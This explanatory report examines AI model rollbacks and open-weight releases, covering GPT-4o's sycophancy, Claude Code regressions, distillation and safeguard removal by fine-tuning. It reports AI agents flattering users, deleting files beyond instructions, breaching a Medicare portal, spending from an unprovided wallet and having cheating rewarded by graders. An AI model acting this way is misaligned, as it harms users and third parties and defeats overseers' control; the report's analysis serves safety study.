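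The lack of a written criterion seems to have mattered less once the update was out. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the day it recognized the fault and began the rollback the next day. At Quad Cities in 2002, operators who also lacked a written criterion took 12 days to reduce the reactor's power after they first suspected the dryer. One likely reason OpenAI acted faster is that it had much less to lose. Exelon had less electricity to sell at lower power, whereas ChatGPT's users kept the service and lost only the update's improvements. A criterion would probably have been more useful before the launch, when the testers had only a vague impression to weigh against favorable numbers.

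### What became of OpenAI's promises

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to make several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would treat problems of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if an A/B test looked good.
- It would give more weight to spot checks by its staff.
- It would improve its offline and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
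- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI was testing for sycophancy by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests with live traffic, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to do well on that kind of score in particular. The live results are better evidence of a real improvement, although OpenAI called them preliminary. They also show that the company could now estimate how common sycophancy was in actual use, which it would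 need to do to set a numerical threshold for rolling back a model.

OpenAI's report on the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the improvement lasted. The report does cover emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the company introduced a set of tests for this with its October 2025 update to GPT-5.

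OpenAI has also developed a better offline test called deployment simulation, in which staff replay past conversations with a new model before its release and study its responses. In a trial with GPT-5.4, they used this method to predict which kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that they got the direction right 92 percent of the time for behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from deliberately difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. In a wider set of retrospective studies, OpenAI tracked only 20 categories of unwanted behavior. Replaying ordinary conversations in April 2025 would probably have produced plenty of flattery, but staff would still have had to check for it.

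The promise to block launches over bad behavior is harder to assess. Before the August 2026 update, OpenAI ran simulated conversations in which an artificial user tried to draw out harmful answers. In the self-harm conversations, 9.9 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke the company's policy, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it was replacing. OpenAI considered the difference statistically significant but launched the model because it had seen no increase in bad responses in online experiments. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

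OpenAI made this decision more carefully than the one in April 2025. The online experiments tested directly for the harmful responses, whereas the GPT-4o trial had mainly measured whether users liked the model. The simulated conversations were also much harder than ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had promised to let worrying test results block a launch even when live trials looked good, and here it relied on the live trials instead.

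OpenAI introduced a stricter check for another kind of risk with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It required an alignment evaluation, which tests for unintended and harmful goals or conduct, before its own staff could use the model, and a bad result could block that use. The public release was also more gradual. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). However, Astra was a new flagship model with dangerous hacking abilities, so its release is weak evidence of how OpenAI handles routine updates to a chatbot's personality. The company's release notes up to August 2026 don't mention a volunteer alpha phase, though it could have run one without listing it.

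OpenAI's update notes have improved in some ways. In August 2024, OpenAI described one GPT-4o update as "bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it had trouble specifying how the answers differed. By March 2026, it was telling users that an update would reduce particular teasing phrases at the end of answers. It has been less consistent about listing known limitations. Two entries from June 2025, shortly after the promise, did so, but none of the five entries on updates to its Instant chat models between January and May 2026 did.

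### Later reversals at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 June 2025, a few weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back an update meant to adjust the length of answers from o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It had deployed the update less than a week earlier, and its automated monitoring tools had since detected an increase in content flags, which mark potentially objectionable material. Software can count these flags, so OpenAI could detect the fault without waiting for users to describe it.

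A drop in quality is harder to measure than a crash, because a slightly rushed answer is difficult to distinguish from an ordinary weak one. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because users preferred faster answers. It accidentally shortened the time at a third setting, Extended, which was for people who wanted more thorough work. The mistake caused no crash, and OpenAI restored the Extended setting on 4 February, 25 days later.

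Anthropic had a similar difficulty in 2025 with bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug degraded some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September, and another affected three models, including Sonnet 4, from 26 August to 5 September. The first bug initially affected a small percentage of requests, and its impact grew from 29 August. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it isolate the bugs. Returning to older weights would not necessarily have helped, because the faults were in the infrastructure. InfoQ noted that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which gives engineers more places to look for faults.

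In spring 2026, Anthropic reversed or fixed three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, after 34, 15 and 4 days. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives a different reason for each delay.

Anthropic spent most of the 34-day delay deciding what to do. On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default. It restored the old default on 7 April.

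On 26 March, Anthropic made a change meant to reduce computing costs when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program should have cleared Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do this at every turn, so Claude gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the problem, partly because an unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most of their sessions. They took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

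The two faults overlapped for 12 days. When Anthropic restored the old reasoning default on 7 April, some users would still have had a forgetful assistant for another three days. A provider that still gets complaints after reversing a change may conclude that it reversed the wrong one.

The shortest episode began on 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to make it less wordy. The instruction limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Anthropic's staff had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, they ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. OpenAI had used a quick system prompt edit to contain a fault, but such edits can also introduce faults.

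Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which give faults time to appear before a change goes further. The session bug had probably also used up customers' allowances faster than normal. Fixing the code could not restore them, so Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April.

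## What remains after a hosted model is rolled back

Anthropic could reset its customers' usage limits in April 2026 because it controlled them, but it could not recall the code Claude had written while a bug was clearing the model's earlier reasoning. Customers had already put that code into their own programs. A rollback determines which model answers later requests. The effects of earlier answers are usually outside the provider's control, and the provider may not know where those answers have been used.

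Some of these consequences keep growing after the provider withdraws the model, which makes them more serious. Withdrawal does prevent the model from giving more bad advice or deleting more files, so for other consequences, a provider that acts quickly might leave only a small, fixed amount of damage to repair.

### Answers that people have already used

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had urged users to act on impulse. If a user quit a job on its advice, the restored version might have advised against quitting, but the user would already have lost the job. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier, but it did not estimate how many acted on the faulty version's advice. Even a very low rate could mean hundreds of decisions. If users averaged three days a week on ChatGPT, they would have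 accumulated 860 million user-days. If one user-day in a million led to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, that would be 860 decisions. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

The bad advice may also continue for a while after the rollback. A chatbot's input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, so a restored version that picks up an old conversation may continue in the style of the flattering answers. ChatGPT's memory feature could carry the effect into new conversations. Users can avoid this by starting a new conversation and deleting stored memories, but only if they know that something went wrong.

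Software teams can often undo code they have merged into a shared program. Most keep a history of every change, and a single command can reverse one, provided that nothing added since depends on it. If a team merges a faulty function on Monday and has written ten other functions that use it by Friday, it has to repair the function in place or rework all eleven. The Claude Code bug lasted 15 days, long enough for a team to write a lot of code that depends on a flaw. Anthropic's fix stopped the bug from impairing the code Claude wrote, but a flaw that someone had already merged could go on causing failures, and could affect more people than before if the program gained users.

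Text that a model has posted online can remain recoverable after it is deleted. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Few people would have come across the posts on such a quiet site, but on a busy one, readers, search engines and companies that collect text to train other models could all have copied them before they were deleted.

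### What agents have done in other people's systems

Agents are models that operate other software, so their mistakes can change things before anyone reads an answer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, states that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions.

Some clear examples come from GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model that OpenAI had recently released to the public. In July 2026 users complained that it had deleted files they wanted to keep. 鹭羽 (2026) reports in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* that Matt Shumer, who runs the start-up OthersideAI, lost nearly everything on his Mac and could not recover it. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, had asked the model for a small set of test data. It produced the data, ran some tests and then deleted his live database during a clean-up it started on its own. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier,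 so he stood to lose about an hour of data.

Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, pointed out that a few social media posts can't establish that the model alone was at fault. But OpenAI confirmed that deletions had occurred and, according to Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, called them rare and a good-faith mistake. The company had also described a similar case before the release. A user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a remote server) numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, shut down the programs running on them and deleted working files. When the user objected, the model stopped and acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

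OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to overstep its instructions, so returning users to GPT-5.5 would probably have prevented some further deletions. It would not have recovered any deleted files. The number of lost files stops growing when the provider withdraws the model, but how many stay lost depends mostly on whether users had backups.

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into a computer system whose owner had never used the agent. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model, and OpenAI could have stopped it without inconveniencing any customers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After trying and failing to obtain non-public data from the Australian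 Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, deleted anything, or set up a way to regain access.

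| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the server has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which helps to explain the first 54 days of the delay. The 29 days it then took to send an email are harder to explain. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

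Stopping the agent on 19 June would have prevented it from doing anything more, but the test file would have stayed on the server and OpenAI would still have had the data. More importantly, the weakness in the server, which the agent had found but not created, would have remained open to anyone else who found it. OpenAI knew about the weakness for at least four weeks while the server's owner did not. OpenAI could not fix it and could only tell Services Australia, so the delay in telling them lengthened the time in which someone else might have used it.

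The seriousness of the breach is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may have done little more than follow the site's directions. However, according to the released email, the agent made the server carry out its instructions and write a file, and Services Australia's own testers confirmed a vulnerability. The missing login would explain how the agent got in so easily, but those later steps would still go beyond ordinary use of a website.

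Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. The portal was offline in late September, so people who relied on its statistics temporarily lost access. The government also spent weeks on a task force and a review, and now plans a regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

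The Medicare breach was one of 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October. Most dated from May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. OpenAI can delete its copies, but the website's owner has to trust that it has done so. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September. This is one of the easier actions to put right, because OpenAI could repay the wallet's owner if it can identify them.

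The hospital case may also have had a lasting effect on the model itself. An automated grader marked some of the agent's answers from this episode as correct. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argued that when a grader misses cheating and rewards it, training makes the cheating more likely. If OpenAI trained the model on these scores, it could remove the effect by restoring weights saved before that training, but it would first have to know which scores were wrong. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

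### Copying a model through its interface

A customer who can put questions to a hosted model can use the answers to train another one, a technique called distillation. The customer first collects a large number of questions, sends them to the hosted model (the teacher) and stores its answers. The customer then trains a second model (the student) to produce the same text. At each word, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the word that the teacher actually used. The quantity that training reduces is the average of

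*L* = −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's word. If *p* is 0.1, *L* is 2.3, and if training raises *p* to 0.5, *L* falls to 0.69. The student never needs the teacher's weights. It learns to imitate the teacher on questions like those in the collection, and may do much worse on others.

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but most forbid competitors from distilling those models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of their requests and, in some cases, information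 from other firms. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, so the totals and the names remain allegations.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy ordinary customer might also reach that number, which helps explain why such copying is hard to spot. The exchanges could teach a capable student particular skills, such as writing code or using tools, but they could hardly replace its basic training. If an answer averaged 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), 16 million answers would contain 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its v3 model on 14.8 trillion, nearly a thousand times as many.

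Withdrawing the teacher model does little about any of this. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Closing the accounts stops the collection, but anyone who has the answers can still train new students on them. All three companies have also published the weights of some of their models, so anything those models learned from Claude could spread well beyond the companies. If a provider withdrew a model because it was too good at something dangerous, a student model might keep part of that ability, and models trained on its answers might learn it too.

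Someone who steals a provider's weights gets the whole model instead of an imitation. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. A rollback has no effect on a stolen copy. It doesn't reduce the risk of theft either, because the provider still has to protect the weights of any fallback versions and retired models it stores.

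### When the fallback version is faulty too

After a rollback, any harm that the fallback version causes starts to accumulate again. OpenAI described the GPT-4o version it restored in April 2025 as more balanced than the one it withdrew. That was probably true, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy at the time, so it presumably had not tested the restored version for it either.

The best-known lawsuit over GPT-4o concerns a death that occurred before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and the release began on 24 April. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. In its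 reply to the court that November, it argued that he had misused the service and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The version he used in his last days was probably the one OpenAI restored at the end of April, when it withdrew the update.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, including Zane Shamblin, who died in July 2025 at age 23. The other three concern people who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite knowing that it was dangerously sycophantic. It is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a death than that it said something harmful.

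There is independent evidence of what the model said in one of these cases. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, talked with ChatGPT for three weeks in May 2025, after the rollback, and came to believe he had made a major mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analyzed the conversation with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI helped develop. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85 percent as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. The conversation shows that GPT-4o could still be extremely sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the version it considered too sycophantic, though one conversation can't show how common this was.

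Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, measured GPT-4o's behavior more systematically. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 emotionally difficult conversations, each with ten messages. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o and with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated tool scored every answer from 1 to 10. For recognizing a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.41 and GPT-5-mini 9.20. The gap was much larger in a scenario where a minor discloses self-harm. In the early messages GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8.

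GPT-4o did better at avoiding harmful advice, averaging 9.70 against 9.28. In a scenario about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Moving everyone to a newer model would therefore have replaced some faults with others. Keeman and Keeman used GPT-4o through the programming interface, so they may not have tested the version ChatGPT's users had. Their conversations were also far shorter than those in the lawsuits. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a ten-message test may miss some of the worst behavior.

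GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for about 100 days after the rollback, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. The withdrawn update had received the equivalent of four days of full traffic. If traffic stayed level, the versions that followed received about 25 times as much, so a kind of harmful answer that was a twenty-fifth as common in them would have reached users the same number of times. OpenAI was still almost certainly right to roll back the update, but the version it restored would have needed at least as much testing as the one it withdrew.

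## Why published weights cannot be withdrawn

OpenAI can choose which model answers ChatGPT users, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it published in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts that release with the GPT-4o rollback. At the time of the paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

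After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still affect how fast the model spreads and what some users do with it, but this influence shrinks quickly as other people copy and change the files.

### What happens after publication

Most people get weights from a hosting site. The best known is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A developer can delete its model from the site at any time, which stops new downloads from that page. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends removing harmful models this way because it can slow their spread.

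Deletion slows the spread much less once someone has put up a mirror, a copy on another page or site. If each of *n* people who download a model has the same small chance *q* of re-uploading it, the chance of at least one mirror is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Suppose one downloader in a thousand would re-upload a deleted model. The chance that at least one person would do so is about 10 percent after 100 downloads and 95 percent after 3,000. At 3 million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b would pass 3,000 in about 43 minutes. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and many downloads are repeats by the same people or their software, but the developer of a popular model clearly has very little time to withdraw it before a re-upload becomes likely.

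Some developers give up the ability to delete a model's weights as soon as they release them. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so there is no central copy to remove. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, used this example in a 2024 report on open weights.

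Users then start to change the files. Many compress them by storing each weight in fewer bits, which reduces the memory a model needs roughly in proportion. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the processors to run it would cost at least $300,000 at 16 bits and $200,000 at 8 bits. Compression lets more people run a model, usually with some loss of quality. It also produces a different file, so a hosting site that searches for exact copies of a deleted model won't find the compressed ones.

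Other users fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, or merge it with other models. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. These users can then publish the results as new models under new names. The developer can ask a hosting site to remove these models, but Casper and colleagues note that sites that host many models struggle to find even those that break their rules.

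Companies build published weights into their products. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish corrected weights, but each company has to notice the new version, test it and install it, and some never will. People who use the model because of the fault, for instance because it answers questions it should refuse, have the least reason to switch.

A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer has to discover a violation and then enforce the licence, perhaps in another country. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

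Legal pressure works better on very large models. NTIA notes that these are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where a developer can identify the owner and send a takedown request. Few people could run the full Llama 3.1 at home, but a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer, where no data center owner can stop it.

### Three attempted withdrawals

Microsoft has taken down published models at least three times since 2024.

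| Model | Published | Taken down | Copies that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 (text) | April 2024 | A few hours later | Re-uploads on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| VibeVoice, larger version (speech) | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | Re-uploads, a converted version and a backup of the code |
| Mage-Flow (images) | 22 July 2026 | Around 30 July 2026 or later | A mirror and several compressed versions |

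404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 because its researchers had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful output. Microsoft had not found anything wrong with the model. The researchers had in effect passed a hold point without approval, but reactor operators who did that could have returned to the earlier power level and run the missing test there. Microsoft could still test WizardLM-2 after deleting it, but a bad result would not have removed the model from anyone who already had a copy.

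VibeVoice can generate long conversations between up to four synthetic voices. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says that after the release, the company found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not describe those uses, though it had warned that realistic synthetic speech could help with impersonation and fraud.

A volunteer had saved Microsoft's VibeVoice code about two days before the company deleted it, and soon put it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public software library. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025) also preserves Microsoft's first statement, in which the company said it had disabled its page until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition by keeping the page closed, because copies were already elsewhere. In the statement now on its page, Microsoft says only that it removed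 the code.

The volunteer also saved the weights, and two days after the deletion announced unofficial software for fine-tuning the model. This would add a feature that the official version never had, because Microsoft had planned to release training code but had not yet done so. The owner of one copy of the larger model on Hugging Face duplicated it from another user's re-upload, and thanks that user in a note. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* was converted to work with a widely used software library. The official withdrawal was itself partial, since Microsoft's own page still links to the weights of a smaller VibeVoice speech model.

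Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a model that generates and edits images, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including copying and resale. Microsoft's *Mage* nevertheless describes the model as intended for research only. Microsoft later took the model down, for reasons that are unclear. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reports that the official pages began returning errors while versions that other people had converted stayed online.

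*Mage-Flow*, a page by a user called M-vdBerg, offers what is described as an unmodified copy of Microsoft's weights, downloaded around 30 July. The page provides checksums, which are numbers computed from a file that change if anyone alters it, but leaves the field for Microsoft's original revision number blank. A downloader therefore has to trust that the copy matches what Microsoft published. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of this mirror, so its level of use is unknown. M-vdBerg promises to delete the copy if the rights holder asks, but the licence allows it, so deletion would be voluntary.

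Some users may hardly have noticed that Mage-Flow was gone. *Mage Flow*, the instructions for users of the popular image-generation program ComfyUI, directs them to compressed files that the program's makers host themselves. The page with those files, Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, still gives Microsoft's address as the original source.

Withdrawals probably fail less often than these cases suggest. All three involve one large company whose releases attract attention, and people write about a withdrawal mainly when copies survive. If a student publishes a model, gets four downloads and deletes it the next day, it may well disappear. Even then, the student could not confirm that all four people had deleted their copies.

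### Why safeguards do not travel with the weights

Many safeguards on a hosted model, such as filters on requests and answers, are programs separate from the model. A developer can publish these filters with the weights, but users decide whether to run them. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks they are worth publishing, because they prevent some accidents, hinder unsophisticated misuse and save other companies from building their own.

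Other safeguards are in the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and every copy retains that training. But a user who can change the weights can also undo it. This sometimes happens by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards and standard tests often failed to detect the change. A company could fine-tune a model on its own customer-service records and unknowingly make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

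Casper and colleagues found thousands of published text models that people had deliberately fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A safety test of the published weights therefore measures only the version the developer releases. To estimate the risk of publication, the developer also has to ask what the model could do after a capable person tried to make it dangerous.

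### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025, especially to review "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder. Aidan Clark had said that the model could not be deprecated once published.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers imitated attackers by fine-tuning it to be as good as they could make it at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. They used the company's own training methods, and outside experts reviewed the approach. According to the model card, even this altered version did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High", at which its policy requires stronger protections. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

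This comes fairly close to an acceptance criterion, because OpenAI had a defined threshold and tested a bad case rather than typical use. Engineers at a nuclear plant also estimate a worst case before each rise in power, but an automatic shutdown keeps the reactor from going much beyond it. Nothing comparable limits what people can do to gpt-oss. OpenAI estimated the worst that skilled people could achieve in the summer of 2025. Someone with better methods or data could exceed that estimate years later, and OpenAI would be unable to withdraw the weights.

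### Releasing smaller versions first

OpenAI tried a more gradual approach with GPT-2, a text generator that it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to produce spam and fake news, so it first published a version with only 124 million. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. OpenAI said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

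The nine months gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. OpenAI could have stopped after any of them, but it could not have taken back the ones it had already published. Others could also build such a model, and in August 2019 two graduate students published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, more than two months before OpenAI released its full model. A developer that holds back a model gains time only until someone else publishes an equivalent one.

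A larger model may have abilities that smaller versions lack, so a safe release at 774 million parameters is limited evidence that the 1.5-billion-parameter version is safe. A period of hosted access avoids this problem because people use the full model while the developer can still withdraw it. That period has to be long enough to study the model's effects, and NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research into social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

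### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, by filtering out documents on it before training. Someone who later wants the model to help with that subject has to teach the model about it from the beginning, which is harder than removing a tendency to refuse.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data was the most successful approach in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added after training, without significantly reducing the model's performance in other areas. Casper and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, add that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing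 power used for training, but also discarded many harmless documents.

The results don't apply to every model or danger. One attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole area of science, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. It is also unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, because defenders of computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

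In the 2025 experiments, a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it a text containing the answers. An open-weight model connected to a search engine might find such texts itself. Casper and colleagues suspect that it would search less well than a model trained on the subject, just as human novices search less well than experts, but nobody had tested this on large models.

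A developer has to filter the data before training, long before knowing how capable the model will be. If the filter misses something, the developer may have to train the model again.

### Making the weights resistant to tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make dangerous changes to a model slow or expensive. Researchers measure how well it works by counting the fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, needed to defeat it.

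Developers of methods to protect models against harmful fine-tuning often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Independent attackers have broken these protections with far less fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues put the best result at several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many methods fail within dozens. The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

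The number of training steps a defense withstands can also make it sound stronger than it is. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs $50, a defense that withstands ten times as many steps raises the cost to $500, which would deter a casual user but hardly a criminal group. Collecting suitable training data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but researchers don't yet know how much it slows attackers.

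### Weights that run only with permission

A developer would keep real control if people could not run the model without its help. Casper and colleagues consider three ways to arrange this:

- The developer gives users most of the model and keeps the remaining layers of calculation on its own computers.
- The developer ties the model to approved chips that contain special security hardware.
- The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form and keeps the sole ability to prepare users' requests so that the encrypted model can process them.

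A developer could withdraw any of these models, or at least refuse new requests, but none of the methods is ready for large models. If the developer keeps part of the model, the user's computer has to exchange data with it for every word, which makes the model slow. Attackers have also reconstructed small hidden parts of models, and nobody knows how much a developer would have to hide to prevent this. Requiring approved chips would exclude many users who can't afford them. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

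If one of these methods did work, the result would be closer to a hosted model than to an open-weight one, because a user who needs the developer's permission for every request can lose access at any time. Many people choose open weights to avoid that risk. Casper and colleagues see these methods mainly as possible stages before full publication.

### The case for openness

Users can keep an unchanged local copy of published weights, so a scientist who began a series of experiments with Mage-Flow in late July 2026 could finish them, and other scientists could repeat them. For the same reason, anyone who had misused the larger VibeVoice model could keep their copy.

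Local copies also let organizations process confidential records without sending them to the developer. NTIA gives healthcare and finance as examples. And people can adapt open weights for languages and cultures that the developer neglected.

Independent researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally and how it behaves after someone alters it. When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, for example, outside safety researchers could examine a model close to the most advanced of its time. Testing tamper resistance also requires weights, so without open models, outsiders would know much less about how easily safeguards fail.

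Another argument is that if only a few companies have capable models, they decide who may use them and for what. Hugging Face faced something like this in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company tried to use leading commercial models to analyze its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI then disclosed that the attacker was one of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

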